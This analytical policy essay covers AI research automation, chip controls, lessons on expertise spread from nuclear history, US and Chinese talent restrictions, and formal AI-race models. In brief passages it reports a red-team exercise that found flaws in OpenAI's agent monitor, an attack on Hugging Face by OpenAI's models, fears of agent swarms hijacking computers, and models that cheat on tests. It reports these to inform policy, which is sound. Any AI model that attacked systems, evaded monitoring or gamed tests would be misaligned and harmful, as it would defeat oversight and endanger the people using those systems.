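Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithmic efficiency to improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Effective compute grows through more chips and better algorithms, so if each had contributed half of past growth and the growth in chips stayed the same, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast. She reckons that people's research output must have risen about tenfold to produce this speedup, since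 experiments still take as much compute as ever. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Neither company has replaced its researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described early signs that it soon might.

### Where the expertise would then be

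If agents did most of the research, a developer's expertise, including some of what is now tacit knowledge, would be mainly in its model weights, and it would need data centres to use them. A law that depends on where researchers live and work would lose much of its force, because a company could move a hundred people supervising agents more easily than several thousand employees. Companies would also gain less from being near each other, since agglomeration rent comes partly from engineers meeting and changing jobs, which agents don't do.

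Restricting chips would slow AI progress more if AI agents did the research. In Greenblatt's model, when people do the research, halving a developer's chips leaves the researchers' labour unchanged and slows progress by 27%. When agents do it, their labour also runs on chips, so halving the chips halves both labour (L) and compute (R), and progress slows by half.

The table applies this to a fivefold cut in all of a developer's chips. The first two rows use Epoch AI's eight-month doubling time for the unrestricted developer. The third uses three months, roughly what Cotra's reasoning implies for a company with good agents.

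| | Restricted developer's efficiency doubles every | Time to make good the cut | Rival's lead in effective compute after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut does not slow research | 8 months | 19 months | 5 times |
| People do the research, with fewer experiments | 16.5 months | 38 months | 8.5 times |
| Agents do the research on the same chips | 15 months | 35 months | 46 times |

The 46 is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that nothing leaks between the two developers, that their numbers of chips stay in the same ratio, and that better algorithms do not become harder to find. But it shows how automation could turn a steady lead into a growing one. In the third row, the restricted developer still makes up its loss in about three years, slightly sooner than in the case with human researchers and fewer experiments, but it falls much further behind its rival. Chip controls would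 then do little more to delay a dangerous ability, but they would greatly affect who had it first. That might tempt a government to tighten them and give the other side reason to see them as a much more serious threat than it does now.

Power over developers would also shift between governments. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California but few of their largest data centres there, so the state would lose influence to Washington and to states such as Texas. Countries that host American data centres could gain influence too, if the owners could not quickly move the work elsewhere.

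Oversight might become easier in one respect, because agents leave written records of the experiments they run, while an inspector can't read what an engineer has learned from ten years of training runs. Somebody still has to collect and understand those records. A three-week exercise by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems.

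Inspectors would also need the company's cooperation, or a law that compelled it, because compute is easy to measure only for someone who is allowed to see the records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Partway through the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable.

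Outsiders may also learn of advances too late. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. If research becomes several times faster, several times as much progress will happen during a review of the same length.

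### Weights that leave the building

The argument for governing AI through chips depends on developers keeping their model weights private. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the results of its training without needing the chips used to train it. AI Frontiers argues that if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips. This is a strong objection to using export controls against misuse. A group that wants a model to help it break into computers may need only a few servers, and no plausible chip rule would stop it.

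The objection is weaker when the aim is to slow a rival's research, because the pace of research depends on the number of agents as well as their quality. A developer with a fifth of its rival's chips could run only about a fifth as many copies of the same model, however it got the weights.

Theft would still undo much of the rival's lead. If the restricted developer in the table's third row stole its rival's best model at the end of the year, it would have equally good agents, and the most important gap would shrink from 46 times towards the fivefold difference in chips. The gap would start to widen again if the developer didn't learn how the model had been trained, but another theft could close it. Each month of automated research would make the file containing the best model more valuable, and so increase the incentive to steal it.

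The United States' November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control category for model weights. This changes little in practice, because BIS had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and a licence requirement does not stop theft. Protection against theft depends much more on developers' own security, and Wang and colleagues gave most of the companies they scored a zero for it.

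## How expertise spreads with people, and attempts to stop it

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a finished model but not the skill to train the next one. While people still do much of the work of training models, that skill spreads mainly when they move. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear weapons, and their experience is the best available guide to how well they can stop AI expertise from spreading.

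### What bomb designers know

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapon design depends on tacit knowledge, so the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, anyone who later wanted a bomb would have the old documents but would need to rediscover much of the craft.

Some of their evidence came from designers at the American weapons laboratories, who described their work as a matter of judgement even though they had excellent physics and computer simulations. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, reports that the laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. At the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people with that level of skill. Designers needed judgement because the simulations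 were rough, and they were often happy if a test came within 25% of the prediction.

The rest of the evidence was historical. If documents were enough, later countries should have built the bomb much faster than the United States did. The Soviet Union had detailed plans from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for Moscow, and still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, Fuchs among them. After Congress ended that cooperation in 1946, the British had to work out much of the design again and did not test a bomb until 1952.

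These delays are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries spent much of the time building factories to produce uranium and plutonium. The Livermore laboratory in California is a better test. The United States founded it in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos and gave it access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. But Livermore's designers were also trying new materials and an unfamiliar kind of weapon, so inexperience was not their only handicap.

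Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, later objected that MacKenzie and Spinardi had concentrated too much on designers. He argued that the knowledge is spread across many specialties, including those of the people who make the parts and run the tests. For example, Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how many of Iran's centrifuges, which spin uranium to enrich it, broke apart for no obvious reason. Engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling them with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a machine spinning more than 60,000 times a minute. A government that watched only famous physicists would miss the technicians who could pass on knowledge like the need to wear gloves.

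If Sims is right, hiring one star is less useful than it seems, because the star depends on colleagues who stay behind. A government that wants to keep a skill at home would also have many more people to watch.

### What beginners and spies managed

In 1964 the Pentagon wanted to know how easily another country could design a nuclear bomb. Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and told them to design one from public sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) explains that when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous weapons designers calculated the result and sent it back. They submitted a design after three years of part-time work. A Livermore designer later told them it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

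This "Nth Country Experiment" seriously challenges the view that only apprentices can learn bomb design. Nautilus concludes that the real obstacle was getting plutonium or enriched uranium. That may be true of a first design, but the three never had to machine plutonium or assemble anything. People with the experience they lacked also gave them calculated test results, which a real programme would have had to produce itself. Their success is compatible with Livermore's early failures if designing a crude bomb takes much less judgement than designing an advanced one.

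The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but espionage helped more than that gap suggests. The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union would have needed another year or two without its spies. It also used foreign experts such as Nikolaus Riehl, a German chemist whom Soviet officials took to Russia in 1945 and who led the work on producing pure uranium metal.

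Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. He adds that tacit knowledge can lose its value. In the 1930s a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually had to hire someone who had built one at Berkeley. Companies now sell accelerators as finished products. AI developers have already turned a lot of know-how into software that anyone can download, and coding agents may do the same with much of the rest. The time a government gains by restricting experts would then shrink each year.

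### Who moved, and in which direction

Carrigan found that countries with successful nuclear programmes almost never built them by hiring another country's weapons scientists, although people worry that a hostile state will do this. These countries relied on their own citizens. In the early years they sent some of them to foreign laboratories to learn, then brought them home to build the programme and teach others.

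Carrigan's main example is South Africa. In the 1950s its scientists understood nuclear theory but had never run a nuclear programme. The country sent students and staff abroad, some under Atoms for Peace, an American scheme to share civilian nuclear technology. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and at least one later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. Carrigan sees the same pattern in Britain, France and China in the 1950s, and later in Pakistan, India, Iraq and Iran. Pakistan's A. Q. Khan learned about centrifuges while working in the Netherlands.

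The United States is the biggest exception to Carrigan's pattern, since Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and many other leading scientists of the Manhattan Project had fled Europe. Iran also appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, to teach its engineers about detonators, according to Dennis. The pattern does not prove that hiring foreigners fails, because countries with good universities may both succeed more often and need foreigners less. Libya comes closest to a test of this. It ordered much of a weapons programme from Khan as a kit, and Dennis doubts that anyone in the country could have used it.

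A state can also drive its own experts into a rival's programme. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked for the American military during the Second World War. In 1950 American officials accused him of being a communist and took away his security clearance. When he tried to leave, they kept him in the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. The delay may have made some of his knowledge out of date, but he still taught a generation of Chinese engineers.

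### The exodus that did not happen

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of its weapons scientists were short of money, and Western governments feared that the scientists would sell their skills to states such as Iran or North Korea. The United States and its allies responded by funding peaceful research and supporting business partnerships for laboratories in Russia's closed nuclear cities.

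No mass departure to hostile states followed, although many scientists moved to the West. Carrigan cites official reports and academic studies that found slow progress in re-employing the scientists, so the grant programmes can't explain why people they had not reached also stayed. If ambitious nuclear states rarely hire foreigners, few may have tried to recruit them. Russia's border controls also played a part. In 1992 officials at a Moscow airport stopped a group of missile specialists who were on their way to North Korea.

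The best evidence for the grants comes from the political scientist Deborah Yarsike Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber, who surveyed 602 Russian scientists in the early 2000s. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and those with Western grants were less willing. But the grants were not assigned at random, and scientists who would consider a job might not take it. The US Government Accountability Office was more critical in 2007, when it reviewed 97 projects in one of the American programmes and found that more than half of the scientists paid had never claimed any experience with weapons.

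So the programmes probably made some scientists less likely to leave, but they can't be credited with preventing an exodus. They also missed the more common way expertise spreads, training foreigners. While Western officials watched for scientists leaving Russia, Russia was training Iranians at its reactor sites, hundreds of them by 2003. Carrigan recommends that governments tell the International Atomic Energy Agency who goes where to train as well as to work.

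### How DeepSeek's staff learned their trade

Young researchers can study machine learning openly, and most of the field's basic methods are public. If expertise still spread mainly from the United States, most researchers at a Chinese frontier developer should have trained there. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) tested this on the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers, using career histories from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. The Hoover Institution published their update in June 2026, after DeepSeek had released two more papers.

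| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of DeepSeek's main papers | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known career history | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese institutions on record | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At least one American institution on record | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five years or more in the United States | 9 | 13 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors had apparently never worked or studied outside China, and that share hardly changed as the company grew. Most stays in the United States were short. In the first study, 31 of the 49 people with American ties had spent only a year there.

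The 31 people who worked on every paper were somewhat more international. In 2025, half of those with known careers had spent time abroad, and in the update only ten of the 31 had spent their whole careers in China. That fits Carrigan's later stage, in which a few people bring skills home and the rest learn from them. Many of the 111 may have had professors or managers who trained in America, but OpenAlex does not show who taught whom.

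The data contain some strange entries. The American institutions include a children's hospital, a fuel-cell company and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers. The records also show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, which does not match published accounts of his career. OpenAlex has probably merged some DeepSeek staff with other people of the same name, which would exaggerate the staff's foreign ties and perhaps their citations. But OpenAlex's records of where people have worked or studied come mostly from their publications, so it could miss someone who took an American master's degree and published nothing. The true share with no foreign experience could be higher or lower than half, but it is surely large.

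Zegart and Johnston's data give much weaker support to their further conclusion that the United States is failing to keep the people it trains. They found that nearly 70% of the American-linked authors in the first study now work in China. But everyone in the sample had worked on papers for DeepSeek, so it could not include Chinese researchers who trained in America and then joined OpenAI or Google. In the wider Carnegie China data, Chinese-educated researchers in the United States still outnumber American-educated ones in China by 30 to 1.

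The finding that China can train its own researchers does not have this problem. If the United States had refused entry to all 49 people with American ties, DeepSeek would still have had three quarters of the authors whose careers are known. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) concludes that export controls and spending on computing cannot fully address this challenge. Hsiao's *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (2026) reports that the 2026 update extends this conclusion to visa limits. A government can still slow a rival by keeping its own experts at home, but it can no longer expect to keep frontier expertise in one country.

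### Is it better to keep students out?

An American government that cares about its lead over China has to decide whether to train Chinese students. Some will stay and work for American companies, and others will go home with what they have learned.

Suppose that a researcher who trains in America and stays adds 1 unit to the American side. One who returns adds m units to the Chinese side, where m is above 1 if returners also teach their colleagues. A student whom America refuses trains in China instead and adds s units there. If a share r of students stay, admitting them is better for the American lead when

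r − (1 − r)m > −s

Suppose home training is 80% as good as American training (s = 0.8) and each returner is worth three researchers (m = 3). Admission then helps the American lead if more than 55% stay. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that about 90% of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States in 2017. At that rate, a returner would have to be worth 17 researchers before exclusion helped the American lead. If the share fell to 70%, a returner would have to be worth only five.

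The calculation leaves out rare but important cases. One spy like Klaus Fuchs could outweigh hundreds of ordinary researchers, which is a good reason to guard particular secrets but not to exclude everyone from a country. The calculation also considers only the lead. Someone who wants all frontier development to slow down might object to admitting foreign researchers because it produces more and better researchers in total.

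### American limits on sharing and entry

The United States mostly controls what foreign researchers may learn and whether they may enter, but it rarely stops anyone from leaving. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* points out that even a researcher close to the frontier of AI is ordinarily free to take a better job elsewhere.

Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people work in the same San Francisco office. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule covers foreign staff and students, but not permanent residents or people with asylum. The employer must get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, and deliberate violations can lead to prison. When applying for most skilled-worker visas, the employer must also state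 whether the job requires a licence.

Deemed-export rules can stop a Chinese engineer from learning the details of some advanced chip technology. They restrict AI expertise much less, because they exempt published information and most university research intended for publication, and the control list has no general category for the skill of training a language model. A Chinese citizen can usually join a frontier developer, learn how it trains its models and later go home without needing a deemed-export licence.

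Trade-secret law covers part of what an engineer might take elsewhere. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while he was working with Chinese start-ups. Prosecutors could show which files he had copied. Few people would want them to pursue an engineer for taking know-how, such as the ability to tell when a training run is going wrong, and that would be much harder to prove.

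The US government has occasionally restricted the work Americans do abroad. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help make advanced chips at factories in China, and some left their jobs there within days. This is a rare American rule aimed directly at tacit knowledge, since it can apply even to people who bring no equipment or documents.

Visa rules act earlier, by limiting who can enter the United States. In May 2020 President Trump barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. Consular officers decide who has such ties, and the government has not published a full list of the institutions. In 2021 CSET estimated that the order could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. Companies hiring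 from abroad also face a yearly cap of 85,000 on H-1B visas, the main kind for skilled workers. In September 2025 Trump added a $100,000 fee for most new applicants outside the country, initially for one year.

The 2020 order targets a particular risk, but the cap and the fee apply to an Indian or French engineer as much as to a Chinese one, because they are meant to protect American workers. They probably do little to keep secrets from China, but they reduce the share of the world's experts who live under American law, since a researcher who cannot move to San Francisco may join a developer in Beijing or London instead.

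Suspicion harms even people whom no rule excludes. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department looked for economic espionage and often prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, though people with strong feelings were probably more likely to respond. The Australian Institute of International Affairs gives the example of Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher who left Los Angeles for a well-funded institute in Beijing in 2020 and had felt that his identity made him a suspect in America. As in Qian's case, this kind of security policy can lead the people it treats as risks to take their expertise to a rival country.

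### China's travel approvals

China tries to keep its experts from leaving. For years it has limited travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and managers of state companies, and in 2026 it extended these limits to AI developers at private companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported on 26 May that people doing advanced work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad. The government has not published a list of the people covered, but officials apparently choose those they consider strategically important.

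The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies have asked top researchers to hand over their passports. If so, employers do much of the enforcing, and researchers may have no formal decision to appeal.

*中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) reports that the requirement to seek approval before going abroad was extended in September to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. It applies even to short trips, according to InternetUA's summary of the same Bloomberg report. An executive whose family remains in China has a strong reason to come back, so the rule can work even when officials approve the executive's own trip. It also limits the freedom of relatives who may know nothing about AI.

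These approvals could prevent foreign companies from hiring China's most experienced engineers. Such hiring is a more realistic danger than it was for nuclear weapons, because American AI developers, unlike most weapons programmes, recruit many foreigners. But most people who leave do so as students or early in their careers, before anyone considers them strategic. According to InternetUA's summary, the rules may make ambitious researchers choose early between staying and leaving. Some may leave sooner to avoid the restrictions, and others already abroad may decide not to return. China would then lose more of its future experts, even if it kept more of its senior ones.

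### The exit rules of September 2026

The travel approvals are informal and work differently from China's new published regulation, though news reports often treat the two as one policy. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced the regulation on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September.

Under Article 4 of China's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism, 2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments may bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken rules on exporting technology in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Immigration officers enforce the decision at the border. The article sets no time limit on bans in technology cases, but limits bans for people who commit crimes abroad that harm national security to between six months and three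 years.

The rule is narrow on paper, according to Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. In *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, they write that officials must find an actual violation and may not bar someone from leaving the country merely for working in AI or for a particular company. The regulation does not require everyone in the industry to ask for permission to travel. It also adds a requirement that officials normally tell people in writing why they cannot leave and how to challenge the decision.

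But an engineer could break the export rules more easily than this suggests. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether conversations, remote access to a computer or files on a portable device might count as transferring controlled technology abroad. They say AI researchers and people who plan to join a foreign competitor need particular care. Officials may also withhold their reasons if giving them could affect national security, and this exception is likely to apply in the same cases where an AI researcher would want to know them.

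China's internet regulator has said the rules target people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But the political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that officials can define security offences vaguely, and that outsiders will learn how officials use the power only once there are cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

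The rules may soon cover more kinds of knowledge. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not those that only let foreigners use a model through an API. If it becomes law, sharing these technologies without permission could become a violation that leads to an exit ban. The controls would then work roughly like US deemed-export rules, except that China could also stop the person from leaving the country.

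China also regulates moves by whole teams. Since 1 July, its rules on investing abroad have restricted sending technical staff to other countries, or training people there, if the technology involved is banned from export. In April it blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. An exit ban on one engineer would not have prevented that sale, but the investment rules might stop another company from moving its engineers abroad before a sale.

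### Safety researchers behind the same borders

These controls affect safety research even though none of them is aimed at it, because many of the people who know most about the risks of frontier models also know how to build them. A researcher at DeepSeek who could explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities is probably senior enough to need approval for a trip to London. A Chinese doctoral student with a background at a university subject to US restrictions might not get a visa for a workshop in Berkeley.

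Published papers and video calls can replace some of these meetings, but they are worse at conveying what researchers don't write down, such as which tests a model learned to cheat on or how often a company ignored its own warnings. Trust also matters, because people are more likely to admit a failure to a colleague they have met several times than to a stranger on a recorded call.

In 2025 the organisers of NeurIPS added a second conference site in Mexico City, partly because many authors struggled to get American visas. This helps a student whose only obstacle is entering the United States, but not a senior Chinese researcher who needs permission to leave China. Meetings that include such researchers may have to take place in China.

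Traveling to China carries its own risks for Chinese citizens who work for American developers. Article 4 applies to them wherever they live, and some of them previously worked for companies such as Alibaba. If officials decided that one of them had taken controlled technology abroad, she could attend a safety workshop in Beijing and then be unable to return to California. The chance may be small for any one person, but many would reasonably prefer not to take it. These employees are also among the people best able to explain each country's developers to the other country.

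China and the United States could reduce this drawback without giving up their controls. They could agree on a list of safety topics that researchers may discuss freely, and guarantee that anyone who attends an approved meeting can go home afterwards. They have some reason to try. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that Beijing's October proposal came while the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety and on warning each other about serious incidents.

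Choosing which topics are safe to discuss would be hard. Advice on securing model weights would help a developer in either country and reveal little about how to train a model. A good test for deception is harder to share safely, because explaining why it works may mean explaining how the developer trained the model, which might help a rival build a better one. Officials who can't tell which topics are safe will tend to refuse permission, so experts would need to write the list, and most of those experts work for the developers.

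## How the number and closeness of rivals change a race

Even companies on the same street, with no border between them, may skip safety work because each fears that a rival will finish first. Writers on AI call this pressure race dynamics. Concentration can ease this pressure by reducing the number of rivals, but it can also leave the remaining ones more evenly matched or more hostile.

### Six teams or two

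*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

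Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution gains as much as the whole difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams when μ is 1, but only half that difference when μ is 2.

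Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A company could be in this position if it knows how many chips and engineers it has but not how hard the remaining problems are. The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Whoever wins will succeed with probability s, so winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

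se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If μ/(ne) is 1 or more, teams take full precautions. Extra rivals make each team more reckless because a team's own carelessness harms it only when it wins, which happens less often when there are more teams.

The four examples in the table use the paper's formulas. They show how the model behaves but don't estimate real risk, because nobody has measured μ or e for AI developers.

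| Teams (n) | Weight of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Safety level if no team knows any capability | Risk of disaster then | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 83% | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Reducing the number of teams from six to two triples the safety level, from 0.17 to 0.5. But with half the enmity and twice the spread of capability, the safety level for six teams rises to 0.67, so a race among six teams can be safer than a race between two.

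### What concentration does to the formula

Concentration can make the race safer by reducing the number of teams, n. But it also shrinks the spread of their capabilities, μ, because ideas pass quickly between neighbouring companies. When capabilities are closer, a team can overtake a rival with a small cut in precautions. Halving both n and μ leaves s unchanged.

Enmity can also cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. Since s depends on n multiplied by e, merging six teams into two makes the race safer only if enmity less than triples. When μ is 1, six companies with an enmity of 0.25 would choose a safety level of 0.67. If governments merged them into two national programmes that each saw the other's victory as a catastrophe (an enmity of 1), the level would fall to 0.5. This is a reason to be wary of proposals to reduce the number of developers by putting each country's experts into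 one state project.

Neighbours also know more about each other, and the right-hand columns of the table show why that may be dangerous. In the last row, two bitter rivals take full precautions when neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when both know both. A team that finds out it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions until the runner-up no longer gains by trying to overtake it. The leader's safety level then equals the capability gap between them divided by e. If e is 1 and the gap is 0.1, the leader takes a tenth of full precautions.

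More teams mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

Public information about capability looks less dangerous in a later model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that a race between states is usually less risky when everyone's capability is public than when each state knows only its own. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The added risk from close races outweighs the benefit of wide gaps only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more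 likely. The race in *Racing to the Precipice* is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins, which may explain much of the difference between the two papers' results.

Whether gossip in San Francisco is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether a lead of a few months would decide the race. So far, such a lead has not. OpenAI led the field a few years ago, but Anthropic was winning by September 2026, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). But automated research could make small leads more decisive by causing them to grow.

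### A rival who is slightly behind

In both of these models, teams choose how careful to be but cannot wait until they understand the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing the race.

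In this model, whether a close race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the states are. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it barely understands. The danger then falls if it catches up, because it can compete using a version it understands better. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises the model as a warning about closely matched competitors, but that describes only the first case.

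American chip controls could produce the more dangerous situation by keeping China behind but still in the race. This doesn't mean the United States should help China catch up, and Stafford and his colleagues caution against that kind of inference. They suggest that reducing hostility may be more effective than trying to adjust the gap. In their model, greater hostility never lowers the risk, while closing the gap can raise or lower it.

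In the model, safety research can also backfire. Suppose two states refuse to use a system that has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Researchers then reduce the chance to 15%, and one state decides this is low enough to use the system. The risk has gone from zero to 15% because the system became safer. Further improvements would reduce it again. Very hostile states might have used the system at 30% anyway, in which case the research helps from the start. A safety method that companies share with each other may likewise do less good than it appears to if they use it to justify releasing models sooner.

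### What these models leave out

All three models assume a single finish line, but developers release one AI system after another, and a company that loses one round can compete in the next. The models also treat disaster as all or nothing, so they leave out what developers can learn from a smaller accident, as OpenAI's rivals could from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, though an American company may mind losing to a neighbour much less than losing to a Chinese developer. It treats precautions only as a delay, although some customers would pay more for a reliable model. It also assumes that teams judge the danger correctly. A company whose leaders underestimated the danger would cut precautions more than the formula predicts, and one whose engineers threatened to resign might cut them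 less.

The model's most important omission for companies in one city is agreements between teams. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest agreements as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, but they don't model how teams would reach or keep one.

### What staff take with them

Engineers who change employers take their know-how with them, which shortens the lead of the company they leave. Some start a rival instead. Dario Amodei worked at Google Brain and was vice president of research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). California's refusal to enforce non-competes therefore probably shrinks μ and raises n, and both changes lower s.

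A short lead also leaves less time for safety work just before a breakthrough. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord drew this lesson from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord argued that key ideas would leak even with security like that of Los Alamos and rivals would stay close behind, so developers should not postpone safety work until powerful AI is nearly ready. Companies should expect even shorter leads if their staff can resign and join a competitor across town.

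Safety practices can spread in the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general idea a "race to the top".

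This is plausible, because a company that keeps losing scarce engineers has a strong reason to find out why. But Amodei is describing his own strategy, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. TIME's *Dario Amodei* provides some outside support, reporting that OpenAI and DeepMind followed Anthropic in promising to match their safety measures to the risks of new models. DeepMind did so from London, so a company can feel the pressure without being in the same city. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so it is hard to know how much recruitment contributed.

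Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The strategy also depends on companies needing people. If AI agents take over most research, an engineer who turns down a job because of a company's safety record will have less influence.

Shared norms have not been enough to slow AI developers. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Evidently, staff at rival companies who had similar worries could not solve the problem by each persuading their own employer.

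### A promise to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies slow down together. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two main reasons: AI's growing role in building its own successors and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

His plan began with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have the same kind of access as employees and check whether a company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to admit them whatever other companies did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The last step was an agreement with authoritarian governments.

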